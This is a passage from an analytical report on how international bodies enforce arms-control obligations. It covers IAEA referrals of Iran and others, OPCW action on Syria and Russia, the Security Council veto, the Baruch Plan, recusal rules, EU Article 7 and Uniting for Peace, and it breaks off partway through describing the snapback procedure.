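The innocent explanation is that South Korea and Egypt committed only minor breaches and cooperated. Fisher and Mayhew give reasons of this kind for the unreferred cases, without naming the countries. Neither country had built anything like Iraq's hidden weapons complex or Libya's enrichment programme, and the quantities of nuclear material were far too small for a bomb.

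Romania's case is hard to reconcile with this. Its breach was also small and seven years old, and its government had asked for the inspection, yet the Board informed the Council. Goldschmidt recommends that any violator that actively helps to correct its breach be referred "for information purposes only", as Romania and Libya were. By that standard, South Korea and Egypt should have been referred too. They would have liked it less than Romania did, since Romania's new leaders were exposing the actions of a dictator they had replaced.

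The Board's handling of Iran at the time weakens the claim that it shielded American allies. When the Board closed the South Korean file in November 2004 and discussed Egypt the following March, it had not yet found Iran in non-compliance, although Iran had concealed far more extensive work for about eighteen years. It could hardly condemn South Korea for laboratory experiments while sparing an adversary of the United States. Goldschmidt calls the failure to declare Iran in non-compliance in November 2003 "a damaging precedent", and it may have helped South Korea and Egypt, both American partners.

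The smaller scale of the violations is therefore enough to explain why neither country faced a demand for sanctions. Their alliance with the United States may explain why the Board did not even inform the Council, but two cases are too few to prove it. No American ally has presented the Board with a violation on the scale of Iraq's or Libya's, so nobody knows how the Board would vote on one. Friendship with Russia or China has done little to prevent referral. The Board referred North Korea, Syria and Iran over objections from one or both.

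### The vote of 9 September 2026

The United States, Britain, France and Germany sponsored the resolution that reported Iran to the Security Council. It passed by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight members abstaining. One member did not vote because it was behind on its contributions, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The majority had grown since June 2025, when the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to France 24's *UN nuclear watchdog declares Iran in breach of non proliferation duties*.

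In June 2025 the Board declared that Iran's case raised questions "within the competence" of the Security Council, as Space War quotes the resolution, but did not refer the case to the Council. It had done the same in 2005, before the first referral.

The case against Iran has two parts. First, Iran failed for years before the war to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Second, since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025, the IAEA has been unable to account for the uranium it had previously measured, including about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%. Iran refuses to let inspectors into the bombed sites. The September resolution reaffirmed findings on both parts, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The resolution also asked Iran to enter talks without preconditions.

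Iran's main objection is that its accusers created the violation. Its envoy in Vienna, Reza Najafi, said the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", and Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi accused the sponsors of using the disruption they had caused as a pretext (The Times of Israel, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*). Iranian officials also suspect that the agency's findings help to prepare attacks. Israel began bombing the day after the June 2025 finding, and Mint reports that Iran cited this precedent in an 11-page note before the vote. Five days before the vote, President Donald Trump said that the United States might soon strike a fortified site near Natanz. ABNA's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, an Iranian account that strongly favours the government, also reports a fear that inspection data could reach American military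 planners.

The attacks cannot excuse the first part of the case, since the unexplained traces came before them. They only partly excuse the second, because Iran has also kept inspectors out of plants that nobody bombed. According to FDD, Iran allowed visits to several of these plants until late 2025, but has since allowed them only at the Bushehr power reactor, where Russia insists on inspections. An American diplomat told the Security Council that IAEA inspectors had continued working in Ukraine, which she described as a worse war zone (Arab News, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). But Ukraine invites the inspectors and does not fear that their reports will help an enemy choose targets.

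Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis", the Arms Control Association reports. In June the three governments had argued that the Council's special rules for Iran expired in October 2025 (Iran Daily's *Iran vows to protect own rights against ‘flawed’ IAEA resolution*). This is a weak argument against a referral, because the Board's duty to report comes from the Statute and Iran's duty to admit inspectors comes from its safeguards agreement. Neither duty depends on those rules.

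A stronger complaint is that Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute provides a procedure for referring the state under inspection, but none for referring a country that bombs inspected facilities. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, has said that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the principles of the UN Charter, international law and the IAEA Statute, according to an agency report published by the Iranian site Tabnak as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Even so, the United States could veto any penalty in the Security Council. Whatever one thinks of Iran's own conduct, its UN ambassador was right on this narrow point when he accused the Council of double standards over the strikes, according to Vesti.bg's *МААЕ поиска незабавен достъп до ядрените съоръжения на Иран*, a Bulgarian news report.

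### What the Council has done since

The day after the vote, the Council met to discuss the committee that oversees UN sanctions on Iran. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said Moscow would not allow sanctions to return "under any circumstances" (The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026)). Britain's ambassador replied that the sanctions were already back in force and bound all UN members. The committee had not met in the year since its revival, so even sanctions that most Council members considered binding had no working monitor. A week later, Russia and China vetoed the committee's expert panel.

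The Council took up the referral itself on 27 October. Russia and China again opposed the agenda and again lost by eleven votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Grossi told the Council that inspectors had been ready to return for many months and called access "Iran's legal obligation". Anews' account of the meeting, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026), reports no decision.

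By mid-November Iran had not let inspectors back into its enrichment plants and still insisted that the American military threat end first, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Grossi proposed "gradual, technical steps" towards the inspectors' return. He was asking for the same access that the Board had demanded before the referral.

### Votes at the chemical weapons organisation

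The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for every member, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. It has no exempt class like the NPT's nuclear-weapon states. The OPCW carries out the treaty's inspections. Its two political bodies are the Conference, which includes all member states, and the Executive Council, which has 41 elected members. The Executive Council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, to decide matters of substance, which is harder to reach than a majority on the IAEA Board. The Conference seeks consensus on such matters and, if that fails, needs two-thirds of those voting.

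The Syrian case tested what these votes could achieve when a permanent member was protecting the accused. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up the stockpile it declared, but chemical attacks continued. An OPCW team could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but had no authority to say who. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, set up a joint investigation by the OPCW and the UN to identify those responsible. The investigators blamed the Islamic State group for some attacks and the Syrian government for others.

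Russia turned against the investigation as findings against its ally Syria accumulated. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria over chemical weapons. In April, Russia vetoed a draft resolution condemning a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun and demanding cooperation with the inquiry. On 24 October, it blocked an extension of the investigation's mandate, two days before the investigators were due to report on that attack. Their report held the Syrian government responsible. On 16 and 17 November, Russia vetoed two more attempts to extend the mandate, the second of which sought only 30 more days, and the investigation ended.

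Russia complained that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had taken no samples at the air base from which the attack supposedly came. These were real gaps that would have justified changing the investigators' methods, though the fighting made a visit to the town dangerous. But Russia vetoed a 30-day extension meant to give Council members time to negotiate such changes, which suggests that it mainly wanted the investigation to stop.

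Britain and its partners then took the question to the OPCW, where Russia had one vote among more than 190 members. On 27 June 2018 a special session of the Conference voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Russia argued that this went beyond the Convention and encroached on the Security Council's powers. It lost again that November, when the Conference voted 99 to 27 to fund the work.

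The new team's first report, issued in April 2020, concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the facilities involved. Syria did not do so, and in April 2021 it became the first member to lose its rights to vote, stand for the Executive Council and hold office in the organisation. The Conference suspended these rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions.

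The penalty was mild and came almost three and a half years after Russia's last veto. Syria remained a member and kept all its obligations. President Bashar al-Assad's government never gave the OPCW a declaration that the organisation accepted as complete before rebels overthrew it in December 2024. The votes in The Hague again allowed an international body to say who was responsible, which Russia had blocked in New York, but they could not impose the sanctions that Russia had also blocked.

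In November 2023 members voted Russia off the Executive Council, where it had held a seat since the organisation began. Four Eastern European countries stood for three seats, and the Conference elected Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania. A permanent member of the Security Council can therefore lose its privileges in a body that elects its leadership by secret ballot. The loss kept Russia out of decisions on inspections and compliance, but it cost Russia no money and did not restrict its armed forces. The vote also required no finding that Russia had broken the Convention.

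### The inspection nobody requests

The Convention contains a stronger tool, the challenge inspection, which its drafters designed to work against any member. Under Article IX, a state can demand one anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, 31 of 41, vote against it within twelve hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. The inspected state can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by covering equipment or negotiating which rooms inspectors enter. It can also wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the disputed area.

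On paper, this stops a great power from blocking detection alone, since it would need 31 votes to prevent an inspection of its own laboratories. Yet no government has ever requested such an inspection, not even those that accuse Russia of poisoning people in Britain and using chemical weapons in Ukraine.

A government that requests an inspection takes most of the risk. It may have to reveal how it learned about a site, and if inspectors find nothing after a delay of several days, the accused can claim innocence. The accused can also respond with a request of its own. When 45 countries formally questioned Russia in 2021 about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, they used the Convention's milder clarification procedure, and Russia replied with questions for them. Western governments may also have judged that a small quantity of nerve agent would be easy to move before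 inspectors arrived.

The IAEA has a similar power to request a special inspection beyond the places a state has declared. According to Fisher and Mayhew, it has not done so since North Korea refused one in 1993, and such requests have become deeply politicised. A procedure that no state can veto is of little use if no one will take the political risk of invoking it.

### What a referral achieves without a sanction

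A referral does not create new legal duties. Goldschmidt explains that the IAEA Board's demands are not binding, and that only the Security Council can turn them into obligations that go beyond a state's existing agreements. He therefore considers the delay in Iran's first case very damaging. In November 2003, Iran had no operating centrifuge plant at Natanz, had no plant producing the uranium gas that centrifuges need, and had not started building its heavy-water reactor at Arak. The Council did not pass its first binding sanctions resolution until December 2006. By then, in his view, nobody could make Iran return its programme to where it had been in 2003. Earlier referral might not have changed this, because Russia and China would still have had to agree, but the Council would have been negotiating over a much smaller programme.

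The 2026 referral did put an official finding before the body that can act on it. Russia and China could not keep Grossi from briefing the Council, because the vote on the agenda was procedural. The Board also told him to keep sending the Council his regular reports on Iran, according to IntelliNews. If Russia or China changes its mind, as both did over North Korea, the Council will have a current record and will not need to start by arguing over the facts. The size of the Board's vote also makes it harder for Iran to present the dispute as a quarrel with the United States alone, though Iran's Foreign Ministry notes that about a third of the Board did not support the resolution.

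These benefits must be weighed against a danger particular to this case. Governments that want to use force can cite a finding of non-compliance as justification, and the Council's failure to act can strengthen their argument that peaceful means have run out. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, soon after the Board's vote. Such an operation takes long preparation, so the timing does not show that the vote caused the attack. But it gave Iran a reason to treat the next vote as a threat, and Iran has since become less willing to admit inspectors.

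Goldschmidt proposes that the Security Council agree on its response before the next case arises. It would adopt a general resolution that applies whenever the IAEA finds a state in non-compliance and asks for help. The resolution would commit the Council to requiring that state to give inspectors wider access and suspend its sensitive nuclear work. If the Director General could not report compliance within 60 days, the Council would meet at once to consider sanctions. This would shorten the delay after a finding and give the Board's decision a legal effect it lacks now. However, the permanent members would first have to approve the general resolution, and each could still veto the sanctions.

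## The Security Council veto and the attempts to remove or limit it

Like most serious reform plans, Goldschmidt's proposal would keep the veto, because the UN Charter lets any permanent member block the veto's removal.

### Two articles of the Charter

The veto comes from Article 27(3) of the United Nations Charter, although the article never uses the word. It requires "the concurring votes of the permanent members", which read literally would mean that all five must vote in favour, but since 1946 the Council has not counted an abstention as a veto.

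Article 108 of the UN Charter protects the veto. An amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Any permanent member can therefore block an amendment by not ratifying it.

Governments have changed the Council's voting rule only once. In 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen and to raise the required votes from seven to nine. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, but the amendment left the veto unchanged, and all five permanent members had ratified it by 1965.

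### Why the great powers got it

When the wartime allies planned the UN in 1944, the Soviet Union wanted a veto that could stop the Council from discussing a subject. Britain thought no state should be able to veto a resolution on its own dispute. They compromised at Yalta in February 1945. A permanent member could veto any action, including action against itself, but could not prevent debate. It would also have to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes.

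Smaller countries objected to the veto at the San Francisco conference that adopted the Charter. Senator Tom Connally of the American delegation tore up a copy of the Charter in front of them and said they could go home and boast of defeating the veto, but they would have no Charter. The United States also wanted the veto for its own protection. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, American experts spent a long time looking for a way to let the Council override a permanent member, but gave up because the administration would not allow the Council to send American forces into a future war without American consent. President Harry Truman later wrote that the Senate would not have approved any arrangement without a veto.

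The best argument for the veto is that it keeps the great powers in the UN. The UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, did not count the votes of the parties to certain disputes. In February 1933 its Assembly condemned Japan's occupation of Manchuria by 42 votes to 1, with Japan casting the only opposing vote, which did not count. Japan announced its withdrawal from the League a month later and kept Manchuria. All five permanent members of the Security Council are still in the UN, though other benefits of membership may explain this equally well.

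The veto also stops the Council from ordering action that could lead to war with a great power. If it ordered UN members to use force against Russia or the United States, they would have to either fight a nuclear-armed state or show that the Council's orders could be ignored. The Korean War was an early warning of this danger. In June and July 1950 the Council recommended military help for South Korea while the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. By November, troops under the UN flag were fighting China's army.

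This defence applies to only some uses of the veto. It explains why a permanent member should be able to stop an order to use force against itself, but it is much less persuasive when the Council is considering an inquiry, a criticism or a penalty for another state. About a quarter of all vetoes have concerned the admission of new UN members, and 51 of the 95 cast by the United States up to October 2026 protected Israel.

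### Nicaragua in 1986 and Ukraine in 2022

In June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The court told it to stop and to pay compensation. Under Article 94 of the Charter, a state that wins a case can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, and Nicaragua did. On 28 October eleven members voted for a draft calling for full and immediate compliance. Britain, France and Thailand abstained, and the United States, which denied that the court had jurisdiction, vetoed it. The General Assembly passed a similar resolution by 94 votes to 3, but the United States never paid. A new Nicaraguan government, on better terms with the United States, dropped the claim in 1991.

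On 25 February 2022, the day after it invaded Ukraine, Russia vetoed a draft resolution demanding that it stop fighting and withdraw. Russia's ambassador was presiding over the Council at the time. Eleven members voted for the draft, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Its sponsors had removed a reference to the Charter's enforcement chapter to win more support.

Neither draft would have ordered anyone to impose sanctions or use force, so neither veto prevented a war between great powers. A defender of the veto could fairly answer that condemnation may be the first step towards force. The United States and Britain cited older Council resolutions to justify invading Iraq in 2003, which gave Russia and China a reason to block texts that other governments might later use in the same way. But this does not explain why the United States needed to veto a request to obey a court,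 since no other country was going to attack it on Nicaragua's behalf.

### The Baruch Plan

The most ambitious attempt to remove the veto from an arms agreement came in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. The UN had set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls. Its members were Canada and the eleven countries then on the Security Council.

American officials had begun with a plan without penalties. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, published the plan in March 1946. An international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could easily lead to a bomb, so any such plant in national hands would be a clear sign of cheating. The consultants calculated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants would need about a year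 to build enough bombs to be a serious threat, and they expected other countries to go to war with it within that year. Acheson and Lilienthal accepted that their plan would only provide a warning, because they did not believe complete security was possible.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American position. Baruch thought a warning was not enough and proposed adding penalties. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed him, apparently because they thought penalties were politically unworkable at the time, but Truman sided with Baruch.

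Baruch addressed the commission on 14 June. According to the text in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked for penalties for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
- possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb;
- seizing a plant that the authority owned or licensed;
- wilfully interfering with the authority's work;
- running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms.

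He then turned to the Security Council, telling the delegates, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." He argued that there would be no time for long debates because a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

The plan would not have amended the Charter. A later American memorandum argued that the permanent members would give up the veto voluntarily, by treaty, and only for atomic energy. It also suggested that the treaty could widen the meaning of "armed attack" in Article 51 of the Charter, which recognises the right of self-defence, to include some preparations for an atomic attack. Countries could then have used force against a violator without waiting for the Council.

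### Which would come first, control or disarmament

The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal on 19 June. The two plans differed most over the order of events.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A treaty creating the international authority and penalties | A treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons |
| Destruction of existing bombs | After controls were working, with no date | Within three months of the agreement |
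| Control of nuclear plants | The authority would own or manage the dangerous ones and license the rest | A committee would study how to check compliance |
| Punishment | Security Council, without a veto | National laws, with international sanctions to be worked out and the veto kept |

The American plan would proceed in stages. The authority would first survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control. It would then take over dangerous plants, while the United States released technical information as each stage required. At some later stage the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Baruch did not say when, and the Americans never specified more than that effective safeguards had to come first. Truman wrote to him in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure others could not arm.

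Each side had a good reason for the order of steps it wanted. Wu notes that the United States had sent most of its wartime army home while the Soviet Union had kept its forces large, so giving up the bombs early would have left the United States weaker. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreign managers and inspectors while the United States kept its atomic arsenal and decided, in effect, when the last stage had begun. In July, less than a month after Baruch's speech, the United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

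Gromyko opposed Baruch's veto clause from the beginning. A cable about the meeting, *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs*, reports that he stressed unanimity without explicitly dealing with the veto. But *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, quotes him as saying that the veto "should be retained in any circumstances". Some other delegates praised Baruch's speech in public but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

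French, Dutch and Australian delegates tried to move the talks to technical questions, where agreement seemed more likely, but another American memorandum returned the discussion to the veto. On 30 December the commission approved a report based largely on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report kept the ban on vetoes that would protect a wilful violator, according to a press account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. In *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, Truman called the result "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

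The Council sent the question back to the commission in March 1947. The commission approved a second report that September, this time with the Soviet Union voting against it, and reported an impasse in the talks in its third report in May 1948. The Soviet Union then vetoed a Council resolution approving all three reports, defeating a plan that would have limited the veto. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, but the vote was not binding. The talks stopped in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

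### Whether the veto clause sank the plan

Historians disagree about why the Baruch Plan failed. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* attributes the Soviet abstention to Moscow's refusal to give up its veto. Wu treats the veto clause as a major obstacle and draws on the historian Bernhard Bechhoefer, who thought Moscow saw it as an attack on the whole postwar settlement. Bechhoefer also argued that the clause let the Soviet Union oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". Gromyko could defend the Charter and say less about his government's dislike of inspectors.

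Williams's 2005 article for the Carnegie Endowment puts more weight on the American nuclear monopoly. Stalin would not accept an arrangement that locked in the American lead, and Truman and Baruch would not compromise. The article quotes Baruch's view that America could insist on its terms because "we've got it and they haven't".

A third view is that no wording would have saved the plan. A history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, concludes that the Soviet Union never showed any intention of negotiating seriously or abandoning its own bomb project. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) blame both governments in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. They judge that by mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had, and that the plan would have failed even without some of the causes.

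Soviet actions support the view that the monopoly mattered more than the veto. The Soviet Union's first nuclear reactor started up on 25 December 1946, five days before the commission voted. That month Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov said that the veto would not apply to the day-to-day work of control and inspection. In 1947 Moscow proposed that the control body could decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Wu criticises Baruch for failing to explore this offer, but Baruch had resigned in early January, so it was his successors who missed the opportunity. Even after these concessions, the two governments still disagreed widely about who would own the plants and when the United States would give up its bombs.

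The monopoly also made the veto clause more threatening, because the Soviet Union would have lost its protection against punishment as soon as the treaty took effect, while the United States still had its bombs. The United States could also count on a large majority in the UN, as the vote of ten to none showed, so giving up the veto carried little risk for Washington. American officials had insisted on keeping the veto in 1945, when they imagined the Council giving orders to their own army, but a year later they expected the Soviet Union to be the violator.

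Removing the veto would not have solved the problem of how to punish a powerful state. Baruch recognised that the final penalty might have to be war. If the Soviet Union had seized a plant and a majority of the Council had voted to punish it, other states would still have had to fight the largest army in Europe.

Zaidi and Dafoe, who study the Baruch Plan for lessons about AI, warn that it is a single case and that private companies, rather than governments, develop most AI. Another difference is that the United States and China both have advanced AI industries, so neither could treat a ban on vetoes as a rule that would apply only to the other. That might make an offer to give up the veto more credible than Baruch's, but it also makes such an offer less likely.

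### Making the accused abstain

The Charter already has a recusal rule, which bars an accused state from voting on its own case. The second half of Article 27(3) provides that "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting", but only on decisions under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement, and Article 52(3), which covers settlement through regional organisations. The Council can investigate and recommend under these provisions. The accused state can still vote on decisions under Chapter VII, which lets the Council order sanctions or force.

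Members followed the recusal rule in some early cases. In October 1946 two British warships hit mines in the Corfu Channel off Albania, and 44 sailors died. Britain brought the case to the Council and, following the rule, did not vote. In March 1947 the Soviet Union, which the rule did not cover, vetoed the draft that would have blamed Albania, its ally. In 1960 Argentina stayed out of a vote on Israel's abduction of the Nazi war criminal Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires, and the practice then largely disappeared.

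Lawyers raise the abstention rule in Article 27(3) when a permanent member goes to war. *The Curious Article 27(3) of the UN Charter* (Opinio Juris, 2008) raised it that August, when France circulated a draft resolution calling for an end to the fighting between Russia and Georgia. The Crimean crisis of 2014 was a better test. On 15 March, Russia vetoed a draft that would have declared the next day's referendum in Crimea invalid. Thirteen members voted for the draft, and China abstained. According to *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)* (Sievers and Daws, 2017), the draft fell within Chapter VI because it urged the parties to resolve "this dispute" through direct political dialogue. Yet no Council member claimed at the meeting that Russia had to abstain. Australia and Ukraine raised the subject seven months later in a general debate on the Council's working methods. In February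 2022, Norway said that Russia should have abstained in the spirit of the Charter, but the veto stood.

The other permanent members have their own reasons for not invoking the rule. In 1989 the United States, Britain and France vetoed a resolution criticising the American invasion of Panama. A precedent set against Russia could have been used against the United States in a later dispute. The Charter also doesn't say who decides whether a dispute exists or who is a party to it. If the Council had to settle that by an ordinary vote, the accused state might claim the right to veto a finding that it was a party and had lost its veto.

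The rule that parties to a dispute must abstain from votes under Chapter VI could matter for arms treaties that send complaints to the Security Council. Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention lets a member ask the Council to investigate a suspected breach. Russia did this in October 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. Most other governments found the accusation unconvincing. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and ten members abstained. Some lawyers argue that a decision to investigate normally falls under Chapter VI, which would have required Russia and the United States to abstain. Their votes did not change the outcome, because the draft was seven votes short, but the United States could block a well-founded complaint against itself if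 it again voted no.

If the votes had stayed the same, a working recusal rule would have allowed the draft resolutions on Nicaragua, Crimea and Ukraine to pass. Each had at least the nine votes it needed, and only the accused state voted against it. But some states that abstained might have voted differently under such a rule. China could abstain on Ukraine knowing that Russia would veto the resolution anyway. If Russia had been unable to vote, China would have had to choose between letting a resolution against its partner pass and vetoing it itself.

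### How Hungary and Poland protected each other

The European Union has a much stricter recusal rule than the UN. Under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, governments can suspend the voting rights of a member that seriously and persistently violates the Union's basic values, such as democracy and the rule of law. The accused government has no vote at any stage, and the others leave it out when they calculate whether they have enough votes.

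The procedure is weakest at its second step. Four-fifths of the member states can issue a warning that a serious breach is likely, but a finding that the breach has happened must be unanimous among all the other governments. Only then can a qualified majority, which takes account of population, suspend the member's rights. With 27 members, the accused can avoid suspension if one of the other 26 supports it.

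The European Commission began a case against Poland in December 2017 over changes that put its courts under political pressure. The European Parliament began one against Hungary in September 2018, citing threats to judges, the press and universities. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, had promised to block any sanctions on Poland, and Poland's government offered Hungary the same protection. The other governments held hearings for years without voting on a warning. Kim Lane Scheppele, an American legal scholar, had suggested pursuing the two countries together so that neither could vote to protect the other, but nobody tried it.

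Poland's protection of Hungary weakened after Donald Tusk's government took office in December 2023. The Commission closed the Polish case the following May. By then Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, had said he would not agree to take away Hungary's vote. The recusal rule prevented a state from blocking action against itself, but the remaining states still had to be unanimous, so a single ally could block action as easily as before.

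The EU had more success by withholding money. A regulation adopted in 2020 allows governments to suspend EU funds by a qualified majority when breaches of the rule of law threaten the budget. In December 2022 they suspended about €6.3 billion intended for Hungary, and neither Hungary nor a single ally could block the decision. A single ally's vote also cannot stop a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A recusal rule is therefore only as strong as the voting rule for the remaining members. Barring Russia from voting in the Security Council would still leave four states with a veto.

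### Asking permanent members to explain themselves

Liechtenstein led a group of countries that tried to make vetoes more embarrassing. On 26 April 2022, two months after Russia vetoed a draft resolution on Ukraine, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 76/262 without a vote. Whenever a permanent member casts a veto, the Assembly must now hold a debate within ten working days, unless it is already meeting in emergency session on the same situation. The Assembly invites the Council to send a report, and the vetoing state may speak first. That state does not have to attend, and the debate cannot overturn the veto. The United States, Britain and France were among the resolution's sponsors.

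A month later, Russia and China vetoed sanctions on North Korea, and in June both defended their votes in the first such debate before the Assembly. Russia has since vetoed, among other things, a resolution on its annexation of Ukrainian territory and the renewal of the North Korea panel. In April 2024 it vetoed an American and Japanese draft that urged countries not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit. Thirteen members voted for the draft and China abstained. The United States had accused Russia of developing such a weapon to destroy satellites. Russia denied this and told the Assembly that the draft should have covered every kind of weapon in space.

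The United States supported Resolution 76/262 but has continued to use its own veto. In June and September 2025 it blocked demands for a ceasefire in Gaza that all fourteen other Council members supported. Russia and China vetoed the Iran panel in September 2026. Nobody can count the vetoes that governments considered and decided against, so the resolution may have had some effect. But the three permanent members that still use the veto all use it on subjects they care about.

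Two older initiatives aim to restrain members before they vote. In 2015 France and Mexico launched a declaration under which permanent members would voluntarily suspend the veto in cases of mass atrocities, and more than a hundred countries have supported it. The same year, a group of smaller states wrote a code of conduct for all Council members, permanent and elected. Its signatories promise not to vote against a credible draft resolution meant to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. More than 120 governments have signed it, including Britain and France.

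These promises have changed little, because the governments that made them were not the ones using the veto. Britain and France last cast one in 1989. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither initiative. When the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, proposed the idea in 2013, he excluded cases in which a permanent member's vital interests were at stake. With that exception, the proposal might still have put pressure on a state protecting a distant ally, but it would have let permanent members veto most measures against themselves. Neither initiative covers breaches of arms-control treaties unless they involve atrocities.

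### Taking the case to the General Assembly

The General Assembly includes every UN member, and none has a veto there. The United States turned to it after the Soviet Union ended its boycott of the Council in August 1950 and began blocking action on Korea. On 3 November the Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution. It provides that if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from dealing with a threat to peace or an act of aggression, the Assembly can meet within 24 hours and recommend collective measures. These can include armed force if a breach of the peace or an act of aggression has occurred. The Council can call such a session by a procedural vote, which no permanent member can veto, and a majority of UN members can also request one.

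The Charter does not support the claim, made by some supporters of Uniting for Peace, that the resolution gave the Assembly the final say over peace and security. Under Article 11, the Assembly can make recommendations but must refer any question that requires "action" to the Security Council. In a 1962 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice interpreted "action" as coercive measures, which only the Council can order. Article 12 restricts recommendations on a dispute that the Council is already handling. Members have since applied this restriction less strictly, and the two bodies often deal with the same conflict at once, but the Assembly still cannot make sanctions compulsory, however large its majority.

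The General Assembly can recommend sanctions, as it did in May 1951, when it asked governments not to send arms or strategic materials to China during the Korean War. Many Western countries complied, but the Soviet Union, China's main supplier, was free to ignore the request.

Two crises in the autumn of 1956 are the best test of what the Assembly can do when the violator is a permanent member. Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal. On 30 October Britain and France vetoed resolutions calling for restraint and an Israeli withdrawal. The Council called an emergency session of the Assembly over their objections, and on 2 November the Assembly demanded a ceasefire by 64 votes to 5. It then created a peacekeeping force to take over from the invaders, and the last British and French troops left in December. In the same weeks the Soviet Union sent its army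 to crush an uprising in Hungary and vetoed a Council resolution telling it to stop. The Assembly voted 50 to 8 to call for a Soviet withdrawal, but Soviet troops stayed in Hungary for more than three decades.

The Assembly used the same procedure in both crises, but the United States opposed the Suez operation and refused to support the falling pound until Britain agreed to leave. Nobody had similar leverage over the Soviet Union, and Western governments would not risk a war over Hungary.

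The UN responded to the invasion of Ukraine much as it had to that of Hungary. Two days after Russia's veto in February 2022, the Council voted to call an emergency session of the Assembly. Russia voted against but could not block it. On 2 March, 141 countries in the Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw its forces, with 5 against and 35 abstaining. In April the Assembly suspended Russia from the UN Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24. The votes denied Russia any claim to broad support and made it politically easier for willing governments to penalise it, but they did not oblige others to do so. India and China, which abstained on 2 March, greatly increased their purchases of Russian oil.

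## Penalties that take effect unless a vote stops them

The main advantage of a permanent member that wants to protect a violator is that it only has to prevent a decision. Recusal and General Assembly votes leave this advantage in place, but reverse voting removes it. Under reverse voting, a penalty takes effect unless members vote to stop it, so the violator's allies have to win a vote instead of blocking one. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has used reverse voting since 1995, the EU adopted it for its budget rules in 2011, and the Security Council applied it to Iran in 2015. Each time, the penalty became easier to approve, and the obstruction moved to a step that still followed the old rules.

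### The snapback clause

Iran concluded the 2015 nuclear deal with the five permanent members, Germany and the EU. If it later broke the deal, an ordinary resolution to restore the UN sanctions that the deal had lifted would have faced a possible Russian or Chinese veto. Resolution 2231, in which the Security Council endorsed the deal, therefore included a clause that diplomats call snapback. An American research institute reprints the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The procedure has four steps:

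1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of something it "believes constitutes significant non-performance".
2. Any Council member may submit a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes on the draft within 30 days of the complaint.
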